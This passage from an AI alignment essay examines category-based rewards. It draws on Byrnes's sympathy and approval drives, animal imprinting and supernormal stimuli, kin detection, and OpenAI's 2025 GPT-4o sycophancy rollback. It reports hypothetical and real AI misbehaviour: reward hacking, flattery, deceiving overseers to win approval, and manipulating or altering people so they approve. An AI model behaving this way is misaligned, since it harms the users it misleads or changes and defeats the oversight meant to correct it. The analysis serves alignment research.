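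Convergence is better evidence that the intended feature is somewhere in the network, even if the network's answers don't depend on it. Lee and colleagues also tested a method that trains a classifier normally and then retrains only its last layer on a few balanced examples. This method needed far fewer balanced examples than ordinary training that included them, which suggests the network had already learned much of what it needed to recognise the birds. A designer may then need only a few labels to select the intended feature, provided they come from cases where the features conflict.

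## When the rewarded category is a person

A few labels can select the intended feature if people agree on the labels. People agree on which birds are water birds, but not on whether a bee or a chatbot has feelings that matter, so there is no agreed list of whom a machine rewarded for others' welfare should include. People can also change, so an agent rewarded for pleasing someone can earn its reward by making that person easier to please instead of improving their life.

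### Who counts

Byrnes thinks much human kindness comes from "sympathy reward". In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes it as pleasure when a friend or someone we admire seems to feel pleasure, and displeasure when they seem to suffer. He is considering whether to build something similar into a machine, which would then have to apply it to the right beings.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two errors an agent could make in recognizing people. A false negative is treating a person as a thing. A machine that did this to everyone might care as little about human welfare as most people care about the welfare of bacteria. The agent could also treat a thing as a person, which is a false positive, and might then spend resources that could have helped people on the happiness of teddy bears.

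Byrnes calls these errors only relative to what the designers hoped for. People disagree about whether to care about flies, and someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post. His real-life example of a false positive is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Lemoine didn't think he was making an error. As with Terri Schiavo, a better learner can't settle a question that people disagree about.

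### A motive to look away

An agent may also have a reason to make false negatives. Sympathy with someone who is suffering is unpleasant, and the agent can end the unpleasantness by helping or by ceasing to sympathise. Byrnes lists five ways to do the second:

- Think about something else.
- Pay attention to the sufferer but not as a person, for example by looking at a deformity and not at the face.
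- See them as an enemy, whose suffering may even feel good.
- See them as unimportant, which weakens the sympathy.
- Believe that they are actually fine.

Suppose that sympathy reduces an agent's reward by 2 units for every minute it attends to someone in pain. Helping takes ten minutes, and the effort reduces the reward by another 15 units, so the agent loses 35 units in total. Looking away after one minute loses it only 2, so an agent that maximises this reward looks away. Computing the reward from the agent's thoughts doesn't prevent this, because the penalty stops once the agent stops thinking about the sufferer.

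Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people don't always look away. He suggests that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion, and that anxiety pulls their attention back to the sufferer. Love and a general interest in other people probably help too. A machine with as much sympathy as a person but none of these other drives might therefore be less kind.

In principle, sympathy also gives an agent a reason to see happy people where there are none. Byrnes struggled to think of human examples and considers the effect small. It could be larger in a machine that can manufacture things, as Yudkowsky meant to show with his mannequins.

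### Faces and voices as a trigger

Byrnes thinks the human brain has built-in detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch, which help label the learned concept of a person. He suggests giving a machine similar detectors, built with ordinary machine learning, and is sure good enough speech detectors already exist. The designers would tune the machine to care about people but not animals. He expects it would still treat animals well to the extent that people want it to.

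These detectors, like those in Cannell's and Byrnes's accounts of the brain, could miss most people and still label the right concept. But a face, a voice and a person nearly always occur together, so training on them doesn't determine which one the machine will care about. It might come to care about animated characters with expressive faces, or neglect an unconscious patient behind an oxygen mask. Artificial faces and voices in the recordings would make the labels worse. Designers could add examples where the three don't occur together, but they would first have to decide which examples are people.

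Lemoine's case suggests that the triggers don't determine what the concept comes to include. He came to care about LaMDA even though it had no face and he mostly exchanged text with it. The plan for animals is also weak. Byrnes says that people by and large want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice, which offers animals little protection when people would have to give something up.

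### Imprinting on the wrong thing

Biologists have studied how the crude detectors that animals rely on fail. In the 1950s, Eckhard Hess put newly hatched mallard ducklings on a circular runway behind a moving decoy of a male duck. He later let them choose between the decoy and a model of a female. Those that had followed the decoy between 13 and 16 hours after hatching were most strongly attached to it. Young birds have also imprinted on boots and boxes.

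Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn reported in 1988 that chicks reared in the dark preferred a stuffed hen to one with its parts scrambled. This is evidence that chicks have a built-in detector in addition to any general curiosity. But the chicks didn't prefer the hen to a stuffed duck or to a stuffed polecat, an animal that eats chickens. The detector apparently responds to something like a head and neck, and relies on the hen being the only suitable animal nearby.

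### Stimuli that beat the real thing

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks different models and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call the rod a supernormal stimulus, and the chicks' response to it is an example of extremal Goodhart. Chicks in a nest never see a bill as thin and red as the rod, so there was no selection against a response that keeps rising beyond the natural range.

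The mistake doesn't always last. Jack Hailman found that newly hatched laughing gulls also peck at crude models, but chicks that have been fed for several days respond more to realistic ones. This fits Cannell's proposal that a learned concept takes over from the detector.

Males of a large Australian beetle species make a more harmful mistake by trying to mate with beer bottles, as Gwynne and Rentz reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983). They suggested that the colour of the glass and the reflections from its small bumps triggered the behaviour. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts that the two biologists then put four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

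National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences* adds that the females are larger than the males and can't fly, so a male searching from the air for something large and shiny on the ground would ordinarily find a female. Gwynne and Rentz's test was very small, though, and didn't compare bottles with females or with smooth glass. It shows that the bottles attracted males and held them there, but not which features attracted them or whether they would have preferred a female.

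### An opponent that evolves

Natural selection has shaped cuckoos to exploit other birds, whereas beer bottles attract beetles by accident. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler, and the hatched chick pushes out the host's eggs and young. The chick then needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers.

In 1998, Nicholas Davies and colleagues investigated how a single cuckoo chick gets so much food from reed warblers. They temporarily put a blackbird or song thrush chick, about as big as a young cuckoo, in a reed warbler's nest. The warblers fed it less than they would a cuckoo. When the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo's begging calls beside the nest, the warblers brought food at the rate they would for a cuckoo. Calls from a whole brood of warblers also worked, but those of one warbler chick didn't. Warblers adjust how much food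 they bring according to the begging calls they hear, which normally track how much their young need. A cuckoo chick calls so rapidly that it sounds like many hungry chicks.

A host bird could try to learn what its own chicks look like. Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that this can do more harm than good, because a bird whose first nest contains a cuckoo would learn to recognize the wrong chick. Suppose a bird nests five times and a cuckoo takes over one nest in ten. A bird that feeds any chick raises 4.5 broods on average. A bird that learns from its first nest has a 10% chance of learning to accept cuckoos and reject its own young from then on, so that it raises no broods. In the other 90% of cases, it raises at most five, and it reaches five only if it abandons every later cuckoo and loses no broods by starting again. Its average is therefore at most 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and any lost brood makes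 it lower. Learning from a detector's labels carries the same risk when an opponent can supply the first ones.

Hosts can nevertheless improve. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40% of nests that contain a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. This protects the wrens better than accepting every chick, but they still accept most of them.

### How people recognise siblings

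Evolution also had to give people a way to recognise close relatives, so that they would help these relatives and avoid having children with them. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, point out that a brain can't learn which cues indicate relatedness, because it would already need to know who its relatives were to check a cue. They therefore predicted that people have built-in cues, and tested two: seeing one's mother care for another child as a newborn, and the number of years spent living with that child.

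Experimenters can't assign children to families, so the researchers surveyed over 600 people about their families, how much they helped each sibling, how disgusted they were by the thought of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other people. Among younger siblings, who can't have seen their older siblings as newborns, more years of living together went with more helping and stronger aversion to incest. Older siblings who had seen their mother with the newborn helped a lot and had a strong aversion, however long they had lived together.

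In 128 pairs, the researchers compared how well the two cues predicted an older sibling's help for a younger one.

| Cue | Correlation with helping | After allowing for the other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the mother care for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Years lived together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in helping. Living longer with an opposite-sex sibling went with stronger moral opposition to incest, but living longer with a same-sex sibling didn't. This counts against the explanation that stable or traditional families both keep siblings together longer and produce stronger opposition to incest.

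Years of living together predicted both helping and aversion even among people who believed that a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* similarly found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness. Unrelated children who grow up together in shared nurseries rarely marry each other. They know they aren't related, but the detector's output doesn't depend on that knowledge. Hibbard's 2001 machine, with its frozen recogniser, could have had the same problem.

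No one would say that a woman who loves her adopted brother is making a mistake. Her love is a false positive only by the standard of what the detector evolved to do. But a machine's designers play the role that evolution played for her, and they would care if the machine became attached to something they hadn't intended.

### Good enough, or easily fooled?

One can read these cases as a success for category rewards. In ordinary surroundings, goslings follow geese, warblers feed warblers, and siblings look after each other, all with detectors far cruder than a modern vision model. The errors mostly involve things that were rare or absent while the detectors evolved, such as decoys, beer bottles and shared nurseries.

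On the other reading, these detectors are worryingly easy to fool. A painted rod fooled the gulls, and litter fooled the beetles. Cuckoos have benefited from the warblers' mistakes for many generations, and the warblers still have no complete defence.

Neither reading is based on a measured error rate. The published cases overstate failure because biologists report the beetle that tries to mate with a bottle and not the thousands that found a mate, but they also leave out species that died out because their detectors failed so badly. The cases do suggest when each reading applies. A crude detector works well for a short time in familiar surroundings, especially if a learned concept then takes over, but works badly if it keeps controlling behaviour while something keeps finding new ways to set it off. An agent trained to increase a recogniser's output is in much the same position as the cuckoo,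 and can change its behaviour far faster than a cuckoo can evolve.

### Changing the person

A reward for smiles or approval depends on a chain of causes. The agent's actions affect someone's circumstances, the circumstances affect how they feel, the feelings affect their face or what they say, and a recogniser responds to that. The agent can intervene anywhere along the chain. It can improve the person's circumstances. It can use threats, or wire faces into smiles, to get the expression without the feeling. It can also alter the person so that they are happy with their circumstances as they are.

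The last of these is especially hard to prevent because it involves no error. The altered person really is pleased, so the reward would be given even if the recogniser were perfect or the reward were based on the true state of the world.

Suppose tidying a flat takes a robot 5 units of effort a day, and persuading the owner to enjoy mess takes 100 units once. Either way, the owner approves every day. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the total discounted effort of tidying for ever is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the robot tidies. With a factor of 0.99, the total is 500, so the robot persuades the owner instead. Hibbard wanted far-sighted machines because they wouldn't supply a drug whose pleasure wears off. But far-sightedness gives a machine more reason to change a person when the change lasts. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a machine that seeks immediate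 approval flatters people, and one that seeks eventual approval brainwashes them.

### Learning to draw from smiles

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, tried a small, harmless version of Hibbard's original idea. They argued that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. They started with Sketch RNN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing of, for example, a cat or a crab.

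In a pilot study with seven people, ratings of sketches correlated positively with contented expressions (0.58) and negatively with concentrated ones (−0.58). The researchers then showed 334 sketches to 28 people, recorded their faces by webcam, and scored each expression relative to that person's average. One network learned to predict the expression from the 128 numbers representing a sketch. A second learned to adjust those numbers to increase predicted amusement and contentment and reduce predicted sadness and concentration.

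In a double-blind test with 76 new viewers, the adjusted sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness. In another with 79 people, viewers preferred the adjusted sketch to the original 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). The ratings were not used to train the program, so they are good evidence that the sketches had improved.

The smiles were a poor measure in other ways. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, and at their own faces on the screen. One viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Jaques and colleagues also cite research showing that many people smile when they are frustrated. The program learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. These may be better drawings, but a drawn smile might also prompt a viewer to smile back.

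The experiment shows that faces carry useful information about what people like. It provides much less evidence about sustained optimisation, because the program learned from one fixed set of reactions and could affect viewers only by showing them a sketch.

### A thumbs-up for flattery

In 2025, a much larger system, OpenAI's GPT-4o, learned from its users' approval. OpenAI updated the model, which then powered ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

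One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But together the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A useful signal can do this even if nothing is wrong with the others. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. Flattery wins as soon as w exceeds one third. (These numbers are invented, but any pair of signals that disagree in this way has such a threshold.)

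*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial liked it, and their ratings persuaded OpenAI to release it. Those ratings measured approval, as the reward did, so they couldn't reveal a flaw that the two shared.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response to flattery that users later regret, but it is also Hibbard's remedy and has the same weakness. A more capable system could earn lasting satisfaction by changing what satisfies people. GPT-4o became sycophantic without any plan to change people, because training made it give more of the kinds of answer that they rated highly.

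### Wanting approval and being proud

Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be a dangerous motive for a powerful machine, because a machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He thinks people resist such conclusions largely because of a second drive, approval reward. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes it as pleasure when people we like or admire feel good about us, and displeasure when they feel bad about us. Imagining their reaction gives a faint version of the same reward, and he guesses some people do this thousands of times a day.

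Approval reward can go wrong in the way GPT-4o did. It leads people to claim credit, hide problems and tell others what they want to hear. Powerful people can also surround themselves with flatterers, gaining approval by choosing who judges them instead of changing anyone's mind. But Byrnes argues that approval reward can also produce a different motive, pride.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh. Hugh values honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, and if the trick worked, the real Hugh would approve. But Alex judges the plan while he is considering it, by imagining how Hugh would react if he could see it now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. This resembles Dewey's observation-utility agent, except that here the imagined Hugh scores a plan to deceive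 the real one.

Pride can motivate people even when nobody could approve. People try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they don't try to manipulate the character. Byrnes also notices that he hardly minds annoying someone by disagreeing when he is confident he's right, which would be odd if he only wanted approval.

Byrnes has substantial doubts, including his earlier worry that an agent will learn to look honest before it learns to be honest. Human honesty may also depend on some chance of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and ashamed. A machine far more capable than people could make plans in which getting caught was inconceivable, so this image might not deter it. He concludes that some motives can survive such an imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically.

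The imagined judge also has limits. Hugh can't assess a plan that involves technology he has never heard of, and the machine's idea of Hugh may differ from the real Hugh. One commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is good. Another asked what would happen if copies of a machine sought approval from each other instead of from people. Byrnes would let designers choose whom the machine admires, using classifiers that recognise that person in video. The recogniser gap applies here too, since anyone who could fake Hugh's face and voice might take his place.

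Byrnes now leans towards a less direct explanation of pride. Someone who loves wine for its own sake tends to admire other people who know about wine, and so becomes proud of knowing about it too. He thinks a dislike of being confused could similarly lead to pride in working out the truth and sharing it. He traces his own scruples about honesty to this, but he isn't sure how the mechanism works and calls it convoluted. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he says he has "strong concerns" that approval reward won't work in a machine of human-level intelligence, though he can't prove that it won't.

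Even a machine with both drives might respect every social norm and still, in many small steps, shift the norms towards accepting the heroin drips. Byrnes offers the optimistic reply that a machine with foresight would notice the drift and count it as bad, but he also notes that human cultures have drifted a long way without anyone deciding that they should. He thinks a workable balance between sympathy and approval probably exists, but he doesn't know how strong each drive would have to be.
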